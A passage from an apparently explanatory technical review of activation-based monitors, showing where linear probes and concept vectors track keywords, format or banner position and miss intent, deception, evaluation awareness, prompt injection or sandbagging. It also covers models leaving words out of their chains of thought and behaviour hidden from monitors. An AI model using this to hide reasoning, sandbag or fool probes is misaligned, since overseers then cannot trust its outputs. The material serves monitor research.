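| Dictionary | 77.1 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| TF-IDF | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Model's own answer | 86.4–93.0 | 80.4–83.6 | 75.6–84.2 |
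| Concept vector | 89.2–93.6 | 81.8–86.8 | 77.0–84.6 |
| Text embedding | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
| Linear probe | 94.3–95.1 | 91.5–92.2 | 85.9–86.3 |
| Classifiers fine-tuned for the topic | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

The concept vectors easily beat the dictionary, but they beat TF-IDF only on environmental content with all four models and on social content with one. On governance, none of the models beat TF-IDF. This comparison slightly favours TF-IDF, which had 1,600 training sentences in each round instead of 1,000. The linear probes beat TF-IDF on every topic under the same cross-validation, though by less than one percentage point on governance.

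The dictionary had high precision, meaning that most of the sentences it flagged were about the topic, but low recall, meaning that it missed most of the relevant sentences.

| Topic | Dictionary precision | Dictionary recall | Dictionary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.958 | 0.316 | 0.880 |
| Social | 0.821 | 0.228 | 0.734 |
| Governance | 0.673 | 0.071 | 0.768 |

The dictionary missed 93% of governance sentences, although at least 54% of all governance sentences contain one or more of its 16 terms. Sentences without a listed term all score zero, so the AUROC could not reach 0.768 if the share were lower. The dictionary missed most of the sentences that do contain a term because its learned cut-off required a higher share of listed words. A filter that flags any match would have had much higher recall, probably with more false alarms, so the dictionary result understates what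 a keyword filter can do.

The text embedding did about as well as the probes on environmental and social content, even though it came from a separate model that saw only the sentence and a description of the task. So these results don't depend on information found only inside the four language models. The probes beat the models' own answers by making better use of the sentence.

The concept vectors' accuracy also depended on the prompt. Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence into a question about the topic and read the activations at the last token. In a separate test on governance, they tried seven versions of this prompt on three of the models. Accuracy varied by about 8 to 9 points for the main concept vector and 3 to 5 points for a probe at the same token. With no question around the sentence, the concept vector was right only 75.8% to 78.0% of the time, not far above the 73.1% for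 always answering "negative", while the probe was right 82.6% to 83.4% of the time. This suggests that concept vectors of this kind are poorly suited to monitoring ordinary text, which doesn't come with a question around it.

Some errors also looked keyword-like. With Gemma, the vector gave a high environmental score to a company's promise to be "economically, socially and environmentally conscious", which the experts had labelled negative. Hazenoot and colleagues think some of the labels behind such errors are debatable, and this one is. But the sentence contains the keyword "environmentally" and no environmental facts, so a keyword-like readout would make the same mistake.

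They also tested whether the scores track how much of a text is about the topic, using artificial ten-sentence paragraphs with a known number of relevant sentences. The rank correlation between that number and the score was 0.82 to 0.93 for a probe that averaged over tokens and 0.41 to 0.83 for the mean of the top five concept vectors. So a higher cosine didn't reliably mean that more of the text was about the concept, at least with vectors read at the last token.

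Building the concept vectors took a median of 12 minutes per model and topic on three to five consumer graphics cards, compared with 43 minutes for the probes. The labels may cost more than the computing, but a probe trained on only 100 labelled sentences matched the main concept vector trained on 1,000 in seven of the twelve combinations of model and topic. For someone who can afford 100 labels, a probe is probably the better choice for a task like this.

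### Does the vector reveal something the text does not contain?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety researchers hope to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. That would be harder if models could leave out incriminating words on request. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests for this ability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when told to reason about a genetics problem without mentioning "chromosome".

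*CoT control the word disappears but the thought does not* describes a pilot experiment on what happens when a model complies with an instruction to avoid a word. The researcher gave 150 questions from CoT-Control to two open models, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS-120B. The researcher told the models to avoid a word central to the question in one condition and to use it repeatedly in another. A baseline prompt didn't mention the word.

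The researcher then measured how far each sentence s of the reasoning was from the forbidden word w:

distance = 1 − cos(embedding of s, embedding of "This is a concept of w")

A lower distance means a closer match. Before computing the distance, the researcher replaced the forbidden word and its close synonyms with the placeholder "[CONCEPT]". The embeddings came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder separate from both reasoning models. The measure is therefore a more flexible way of searching the text than keyword matching, but it doesn't read the reasoning model's activations, so it can't detect a thought that left no trace in the text.

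Nemotron used the word or a synonym in every chain of thought where it was supposed to avoid the word. GPT-OSS avoided both the word and its synonyms in 14 of 150 chains. The average distance for sentences without the word was 0.89 to 0.90, but the closest sentence in those 14 chains had a distance of about 0.78. The researcher took this lower distance as evidence that GPT-OSS had avoided the word but not the thought.

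The comparison is unfair because it compares a minimum with an average. Even if nothing special happens in a chain of thought, its lowest distance will be below its average. For example, if the distances of 50 sentences vary independently around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest will be about 0.79 on average. The mean distance in the 14 chains was about 0.90, the same as for other sentences without the word.

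The researcher reports that a control with irrelevant forbidden words showed no dip, with the mean distance staying around 0.8 to 0.9. However, this mean should not be compared with a minimum of 0.78. A better control would compare the lowest distances for relevant and irrelevant words in the same chains of thought.

Yueh-Han Chen, the lead author of the CoT-Control paper, raised a different objection, that the forbidden words are central to the questions, so any correct reasoning will be close to them in meaning. The experiment's figures fit this explanation. The choice of question accounted for about 92% of the variation in average distance for Nemotron and 88% for GPT-OSS, while the instruction accounted for less than 1% for either. The researcher replied that a monitor doesn't need to distinguish hidden thoughts from ordinary on-topic reasoning, because it would detect the concept either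 way. That may be enough for finding texts on a topic, but not for finding concealment, because a monitor could identify the topic from the question alone.

The placeholder may also have distorted the results for chains that contained the word. Both "[CONCEPT]" and the reference sentence, "This is a concept of w", include the word "concept", which could make the edited sentences look more similar to the reference sentence. This might explain part of the correlation of −0.36 to −0.43 between a sentence's distance and how often it originally used the forbidden terms. The 14 clean chains had no placeholders, so this doesn't affect the 0.78 figure.

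The experiment is weak evidence that embeddings can catch a concept that a keyword filter misses. The researcher hasn't yet varied the embedding model, the text-splitting method or the wording of the reference sentence. The researcher also plans to use the reasoning models' own activations if computing resources allow.

An experiment that aims to show that a vector reveals something beyond the text has to keep the text the same while the model's internal state differs. The Gemma 3 27B replication kept the output the same, since the model copied the same sentence whether or not it was thinking about blood. But the prompt contained the word "blood", so a keyword search would have found it there. The J-lens readings of "fake" and "fictional" are better evidence, because they appeared while the model was still processing its prompt and the researchers could link them to its later behaviour.

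Models that learned a secret in training avoid the problem with the prompt, because the secret is in their weights. Rumbelow examined 21 models trained to hide a secret word, and looked for regions of activations that didn't exist in the original model. In 19 of the 21, tokens decoded from these regions were related to the secret. This is fairly good evidence that activations can reveal a concept a model has been trained not to write. However, Rumbelow already knew the secret words when judging whether the tokens were related. In a stricter test, people who don't know the word would use the tokens to pick it from a list of candidates.

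## When the score follows particular words

The average reflects both the wording and the meaning of the anchor phrases. If the phrases share more wording than meaning, the resulting direction works much like a keyword list.

### Wording and meaning in the average

In an invented example, each anchor for deception is the sum of two perpendicular components, one of length 2 for its wording and one of length 1 for its meaning. Let w be a unit vector for the word "lie" and m a unit vector for deception. If every anchor uses the word "lie", every anchor equals 2w + m, and so does their mean, which has length √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.236.

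- An activation that contains only the word points along w, so its cosine with the mean is 2/√5 = 0.894.
- An activation that contains only the meaning points along m, so its cosine is 1/√5 = 0.447.

The word alone scores twice as high as the meaning alone, and a hundred more anchors with "lie" in them would not change this.

Now suppose that four anchors use four unrelated wordings, with perpendicular unit vectors w₁ to w₄. Each wording appears in only one of the four anchors, so the mean is

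c = (2/4)(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) + m

Each wording component has shrunk from 2 to 0.5, while the meaning component is still 1. The length of c is √(4 × 0.5² + 1²) = √2. A text with only one of the four wordings now scores 0.5/√2 = 0.354, and a text with only the meaning scores 1/√2 = 0.707.

This comparison makes the second direction look better than it is, because real text always expresses its meaning in words. A fairer comparison is between a text that uses an anchor's word with an unrelated meaning u (2w₁ + u) and a text that describes a deception in new words v (2v + m). Both activations have length √5.

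| Text | All anchors share one word | Four unrelated wordings | 25 unrelated wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an anchor's word | 0.894 | 0.354 | 0.074 |
| Only the meaning | 0.447 | 0.707 | 0.928 |
| An anchor's word, another meaning | 0.800 | 0.316 | 0.066 |
| The meaning in new words | 0.200 | 0.316 | 0.415 |

With four wordings, the two realistic texts get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Ranking the deception higher takes more than four. The ratio of 2 to 1 is made up. The vectors for real synonyms are also not perpendicular, so "lie", "lied" and "lying" probably count as little more than one wording.

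A baseline that uses "lie" in many other senses would have a mean of about 2w, so subtracting that mean from 2w + m would leave only m.

### Malicious prompts and harmless imitations

Most of the evidence that real readouts follow particular words comes from probes trained to detect malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups at the widest gap between them, on the last-layer activation of each prompt's last token.

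The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, but they did much worse on new datasets. The figures below are accuracies in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

| Malicious training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
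|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

The best result on HarmBench for any of the seven models was 30.5%, and the worst was 0%.

These figures show that the probes failed as detectors, but not that the direction had lost all information about malicious intent. Each new test set contains only one class, so accuracy depends on where the threshold lies. A probe could score every HarmBench prompt above every Dolly prompt and still classify both sets as harmless. Sentence form may also explain part of the failure. The two malicious training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had partly learned to distinguish questions from instructions would classify the new malicious prompts as harmless.

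Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short word sequences. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, so words alone are enough to do well on these tests. The result doesn't show that the probes relied on words, because a probe that tracked harmfulness perfectly would also have done well.

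In a more direct experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that tracked harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. The table shows the results for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts that the probe correctly classified as harmless.

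| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The Llama probe flagged about four out of five harmless imitations. It can't have been responding to words like "bomb", because GPT-4o had replaced them. A keyword list would have passed "How to make a bread", so the probe did worse here than a list. The recovery after rewording suggests that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts, which Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns.

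Two things weaken this conclusion a little. The replacement instructions asked for words that looked or sounded similar, and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", so a language model may read some of the replacements as misspellings of the original request. It would also help to know whether the probes also pass the harmful originals when those are reworded in the same way. If they do, phrasing would explain nearly all of the probes' behavior.

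To test for trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. We would expect this from a readout that responds to "kill", but these prompts also resemble malicious ones in their how-to phrasing, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of trigger words from the effect of phrasing.

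Neither the classifier nor the layer made much difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts correctly. Even at the first layer, where activations contain little context, accuracy on familiar datasets was 94% to 98%, so the probes could do well on these tests with little information about the prompt's overall meaning.

The models themselves seem to have had better information available. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. But word counts can also largely separate these ordinary datasets. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have better tested whether they held information the probes had missed.

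### Removing the words that give the answer away

According to the abstract of *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of linear probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models when the researchers removed highly predictive words. The abstract doesn't name the datasets or explain how the researchers chose the words.

With an AUROC below 0.10, the probe ranked the examples almost completely in reverse rather than at random. Flipping the sign of its score would give an AUROC above 0.90.

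The editing itself could cause a reversal like this. Suppose a probe scores each prompt by counting its alarming words. Malicious prompts average 3 and harmless ones average 1, perhaps because they ask how to "kill" a process. If the researchers remove the alarming words from only the malicious prompts, those prompts score 0 and the harmless ones still average 1. The probe now ranks the harmless prompts higher, although its rule hasn't changed. If the researchers removed the same words from both groups, every prompt would score 0 and the AUROC would be 0.5.

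The fall is strong evidence that the probes depended on the removed words, but its size alone doesn't show how much other information they used. To work that out, a researcher also needs to know how the edits affected both groups.

The same study also compared malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. An invented example is "How do I stop my ex from tracking my phone?" and "How do I track my ex's phone without her stopping me?" Standard probes had further weaknesses on such pairs. The proposed remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, trains a probe on matched pairs so that it can't succeed by using shortcuts such as shared vocabulary. In the notation of the anchor example, a pair consists of 2w + m and 2w + u, so the word cancels in their difference, m − u.

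The abstract reports a substantial improvement on same-vocabulary pairs, but describes the experiment as a preliminary pilot and gives no figures. The idea is easy to apply to anchor phrases, because a researcher can average the differences within such pairs without training anything. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's gender pairs, by contrast, the sentence stayed the same except for the word that carried the concept.

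How much particular words matter also depends on the benchmark. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that classifiers based on TF-IDF, a weighted word count, did well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially when the training and test sets shared distinctive keywords. They did much worse when the researchers held out keywords, matched the vocabulary of the two classes, or provided few labeled examples.

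### One alarming term in a long conversation

A probe can score most of a text sensibly and still raise a false alarm because of how it pools the token scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in streaming probes, which score a conversation as the model generates it. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, a subject whose vocabulary also appears in ordinary science.

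One false alarm came from a user who suggested "Neo-Ebola" while asking for names for fictional diseases in a science-fiction novel. The probe that raised it, SWiM, gives each token a linear score and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. During training, the highest-scoring windows get most of the weight, much like taking the maximum, so a few tokens can decide the result. Earlier work had included a lot of harmless scientific text in training, but the false alarms persisted.

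The proposed alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows. Suppose a harmless text has one window scoring 8 and the rest scoring 0, while a harmful text has ten windows scoring 3. The harmless text ranks higher by maximum score (8 versus 3) but lower by the average of the top eight (1 versus 3).

The protection is weaker than this example suggests. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single token can be in up to 16 windows, and one very high token score can raise the scores of all eight selected windows. To discourage isolated spikes, He and colleagues added a training penalty on uneven scores within harmless conversations. They did not apply the penalty to harmful conversations because real evidence of harm may occur in several separate places.

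The table shows log-space AUROC, in percent, on biological conversations. This measure covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives equal weight to the ranges below and above 1%.

| Pooling method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWiM | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Average of top eight windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top eight with penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

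This is a large improvement at very low false-alarm rates, the range that matters for monitoring. Ordinary AUROC gives that range little weight, so for the Llama probe it rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%.

The averages combine very different results from two test sets. The improved Llama probe scored 96.00% when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 68.29% when they were also about biology. The harmful examples differed too, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap. A chemistry comparison kept the harmful examples the same and changed only the harmless chats. The same method scored 87.63% against random chats and 68.00% against chats about chemistry. However, it scored 99.87% against science questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, so technical terms alone did not always cause false alarms. The exam format may have made those questions easy to recognise as harmless.

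He and colleagues also built a test set around 64 biological keywords. A language model placed them in innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. A second model rated how suspicious the resulting prompts were, and the researchers kept the 448 with the lowest possible rating. All the probes did worse on these than on the main test sets. The new method's AUROC was 1.53 percentage points above SWiM's with Llama and 2.66 points above it with Qwen, but the method came second overall with both models. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so the problem isn't limited to linear probes.

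The remaining errors look similar. Most of the probes, including the new one, flagged users who wanted tips for Plague Inc., a game about spreading a virus. He and colleagues acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause problems, because several windows can score high even when the user has no harmful intent. Pooling can stop one word from deciding the result, but the pooled score still measures the topic rather than the user's intent.

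Another of their experiments shows that these probes don't depend on the literal words in a text. They encoded users' messages with five ciphers, such as replacing each letter with a number. When the model hadn't learned the cipher, the probes did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 57% to 67%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read it, the same probes reached 96% to 99% without being retrained.

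The cipher result rules out a probe that only recognises particular tokens, but the probe may still respond to a decoded word, such as the name of a disease. A readout can therefore be keyword-like by following either the tokens on the page or the model's representation of a word, whatever form the word takes. Ciphers and translations test only for the first kind of error, while harmless sentences about the same disease test for the second.

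### The case that harmful intent has a direction

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion than Wang and colleagues, after testing 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from four families. Each family included a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version that other developers had modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

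Llorente-Saguer built directions using 100 malicious prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each prompt's vector held the highest value that each activation entry reached across the prompt's tokens. One direction was the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. Another came from an algorithm that adjusted the direction's weights to rank the training prompts correctly.

| Direction | Mean AUROC | Malicious prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
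|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Fitted | 0.982 | 79.7% |

The first row is the most relevant to anchor phrases because its direction is an average, although it was still computed from labelled prompts. The direction stopped improving after about 50 prompts per class.

Several controls address the possibility that the directions follow something trivial.

- **Punctuation.** Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, and almost none of the Alpaca prompts ended with punctuation. A classifier that looked only at this had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from all prompts.
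- **New datasets.** The fitted direction had an average AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench, another set of malicious requests, when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. Neither malicious set had contributed to the direction.
- **Alarming but harmless prompts.** With harmless prompts from XSTest, the corresponding figures were 0.979 and 0.975.
- **Simple baselines.** A random direction did much worse, as did perplexity, which measures how improbable a prompt is according to the model. Both had AUROCs below 0.78 on every model.

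The XSTest result is the best evidence that the direction does not mainly follow trigger words. A direction that mainly followed words like "kill" should have done worse on XSTest than on Alpaca, but this one did slightly better. The plain difference between means showed the same pattern on HarmBench, averaging about 0.97 for XSTest and 0.95 for Alpaca.

Sentence form could still explain part of this. The harmless XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, while the malicious prompts in all three datasets are mostly instructions. Malicious datasets also share words about weapons, drugs and hacking, so a direction that works on a new dataset may still depend on those words. None of the controls listed above compares the direction with a classifier based only on the words, or uses malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. The controls make it less likely that a few trigger words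 explain the result, but a broader mixture of vocabulary and phrasing still could.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues counted prompts on the wrong side of a fixed threshold, while Llorente-Saguer measured ranking. If every XSTest prompt scored above the threshold and every malicious prompt scored higher, the false-alarm rate would be 100% and the AUROC would be 1. The studies also used different training data. Llorente-Saguer's malicious and harmless training prompts were both mostly instructions, so a probe was less able to separate them by detecting instructions. Punctuation is unlikely to explain why Wang and colleagues' probes failed on the cleaned prompts, because HarmBench prompts have no final punctuation and the probes failed on their cleaned versions too.

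*Structured but Silent* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a trained linear probe can detect more than particular words. In the study, probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which kinds of capability a user's query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, they were right about the targeted aspect of the query 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for two classifiers that saw only the text, one based on word sequences and one on sentence embeddings. The probes still made many mistakes, and capability requirements are a different kind of concept from deception or harm.

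### From trained probes to anchor averages

A trained probe and an anchor average both score an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, though the cosine also divides by length. If either set of weights responds to the word "lie", adding that word to a text will tend to raise the score, so a researcher can use the same tests on both. But the two methods choose their weights differently, so a flaw in a probe's direction doesn't prove that an averaged direction has the same flaw.

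A probe can rely on a cue that an average mostly ignores. Llorente-Saguer gives the formula for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic fitted direction that accounts for the spread within each class. If the entries vary independently, each weight is the gap between the class means divided by the variance. If meaning has a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, while a final full stop has a gap of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, then meaning gets a weight of 1 and the full stop gets a weight of 20.

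| Direction | Weight on meaning | Weight on the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 |

The fitted direction detects almost nothing but full stops because the cue is so consistent. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the meaning direction.

The mean difference can also depend heavily on a word when a support vector machine's direction does not. Suppose that 90 of 100 deceptive examples are 2w + m, the other ten are m, and the honest examples are all zero. The ten examples without the word "lie" only reduce the coefficient of w in the mean difference from 2 to 1.8. The mean difference is then 1.8w + m, and an activation with only the word has a cosine of 0.87 with it. A support vector machine has to classify those ten examples correctly too, and the widest gap between the classes runs along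 m, so its direction has no w component.

In real activations, mean-difference and fitted directions are often close. Across Llorente-Saguer's 12 models, the angle between them averaged 9.1 degrees and ranged from 1 to 25 degrees. Changing how the tokens were pooled made a much larger difference, about 73 degrees. Mean-difference and fitted directions also tied in the AxBench results for Gemma-2-2B-it. When both come from the same texts, they probably share many of their errors.

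One result from *False Sense of Security* applies more directly to averages. Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which doesn't use labels, to plot the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Malicious prompts and their cleaned versions formed similar clusters, and prompts from other datasets formed separate ones. If "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" have similar activations, an average of prompts like the first will probably also be close to prompts like the second. Such a plot shows only the largest differences, though, so subtracting a baseline with the same phrasing might still leave a direction useful for detecting harm.

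None of these studies tested a direction averaged from a few handwritten phrases. Anchor phrases could be worse than the benchmark prompts, because one author may reuse the same few words and sentence patterns. But that author can vary the wording and write baseline sentences that use the same words and patterns without the concept. The researchers who trained probes on existing benchmarks had much less control over the wording and the baseline.

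## When the score follows format or text already on the page

Removing words such as "lie" from the anchors does not fix two other errors. The first is that a readout can detect the layout or genre that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. For example, if the anchors for deception are all emails and the baseline texts are all encyclopedia entries, the direction will respond to greetings and first names, and an honest email may score high.

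A readout can also be right about the concept only because the text states it openly. If a model's instructions include "give the buyer a false mileage", we learn nothing from a high deception score that we couldn't learn by reading the instructions.

### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaved better when it recognised a test would make safety tests unreliable. The J-lens readings of "fictional" are one sign of evaluation awareness, but much of the evidence comes from probes that separate test prompts from ordinary requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for one such probe. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.584, and one that used only the number of special characters reached 0.598.

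Those two checks don't rule out format in general. Benchmark questions often follow a fixed template, such as four lettered options, while users write freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context with a two-by-two design that crossed prompt format (benchmark or free-form) with context (evaluation or ordinary use).

The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions without marking a correct answer or mentioning a test. For free-form evaluation prompts, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations. Devbunova trained the standard linear probe only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, matched in length, and trained the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each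 probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications followed the template almost perfectly. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user requests in an academic tone but kept their layout, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation, so formality doesn't explain the result. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing the answers raised the share of rewrites classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

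It is less clear that the paired probe learned what an evaluation is. Its test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues as a second type of text. A single line of dialogue also contains little to suggest a test, so a probe that classifies it as ordinary use isn't obviously wrong. Devbunova claims only that probes trained in the standard way fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The study covers linear probes on one model.

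### Format in averaged directions

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar problem in directions computed as differences between means, which are closer to anchor averages than trained probes are. Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then used each with the same tasks. Each of the 36 pairs of evaluation and ordinary-use prompts gave one direction in each of ten open models.

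Directions from the same combination but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.375 for directions from different combinations. The direction therefore depended far more on the wording of the framing than on the choice of tasks, and adding more tasks would hardly change it.

Averaging over more framings should help. If the differences between framings are unrelated, a single direction has a cosine of about √0.375 = 0.61 with the part they all share. Averaging nine directions raises this to about 0.92, though the shared part can still contain things other than the concept.

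The prompts used to score a direction can also make the score misleading. Noël examined the set behind the 0.816 result, in which the evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier trained on this set separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for the evaluation prompts and "write" and "message" for the user requests. This shows that a direction could do well on the set by responding to format. It doesn't show that word counts are the better method, because the classifier had seen labels from this set and the directions had not.

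To measure how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël took 204 matched pairs of prompts that another researcher had used to build an evaluation-awareness direction. For each pair, Noël chose at random which prompt counted as the positive example, then averaged the differences as usual. The score was how far the AUROC at the best layer fell above or below 0.5. The meaningless directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another.

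An AUROC of 0.69 isn't evidence of anything in this case, even though guessing would give 0.5, because choosing the best of many layers and ignoring the sign both raise the score that a meaningless direction can reach. Noël criticizes the measurement, and the experiments don't settle whether models represent that they are being evaluated.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that this direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching should remove most of the effect of layout, but Noël's pairs also shared identical tasks, and the directions built from them still depended heavily on the framing.

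### A banner with no meaning

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or an email for an AI agent to read and follow. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to test a linear probe for detecting these attacks. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks and added a banner with malicious instructions to one screenshot in each.

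The probe separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The same probe then scored new screenshots in which the banner had different content but the same position and colour.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
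| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

A meaningless banner triggered the probe as reliably as a malicious one, and the probe did not distinguish between them. The labels recorded only whether a banner was present, so training did not require the probe to learn anything more specific. The 0.998 alone therefore does not show that the model recognises malicious instructions internally.

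*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a workshop paper with the same setup and figures, includes the caution that these controls "do not prove content blindness". The malicious banner scored above the one with harmless instructions on 90% of the matched screenshots, so the probe may have picked up part of the meaning. But there were only five harmless texts, and with only 20 test tasks, the 95% interval around 0.489 is wide, from 0.327 to 0.647. The scrambled text also kept the attack's punctuation and capitals, so the probe could have been responding to those.

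Li and colleagues also placed injections in the text that the agent reads. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 for text in the page's code and 0.771 for text returned by a tool, while a classifier given four numbers about each step scored 1.000 on both. One of those numbers was the change in prompt length from the same step without an attack, which is zero for every clean step by definition. A real monitor wouldn't have this number, but the result shows that a classifier could pass the test without reading the injected text.

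Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, extended the work to six text-only agents. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, nearly as high as that of linear probes on activations. To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with three harmless cases. The first, a clean twin, is the same point in the same task without the injection. The second, a look-alike, is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The third is an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

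They also trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the negative examples, and with attacks in plain text among the positive ones. The table gives the median percentage flagged across the six models.

| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in plain text (should be flagged) | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
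| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |

Most of the improvement came from the training examples. The new probes also used a different training algorithm, but probes trained with that algorithm on the standard examples still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. The standard probes had learned something about the attack as well as its position and formatting, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87.

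For anchor phrases, the counterpart of a look-alike is a baseline text in the same format, such as an honest email.

### Evidence that any reader could see

A probe can also score well by detecting text that gives the answer away. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval tested this in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, using linear probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The transcripts often contained open evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or a chain of thought that discussed it. The researchers filtered out these revealing tokens, which is standard practice when testing monitors that read only a model's output.

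In the workshop version of the paper, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words.

| Behaviour | AUROC with revealing text | AUROC on models that don't verbalise the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging probe's performance fell from good to little better than guessing. This is a serious problem for using probes to catch a model that keeps its intentions out of its text.

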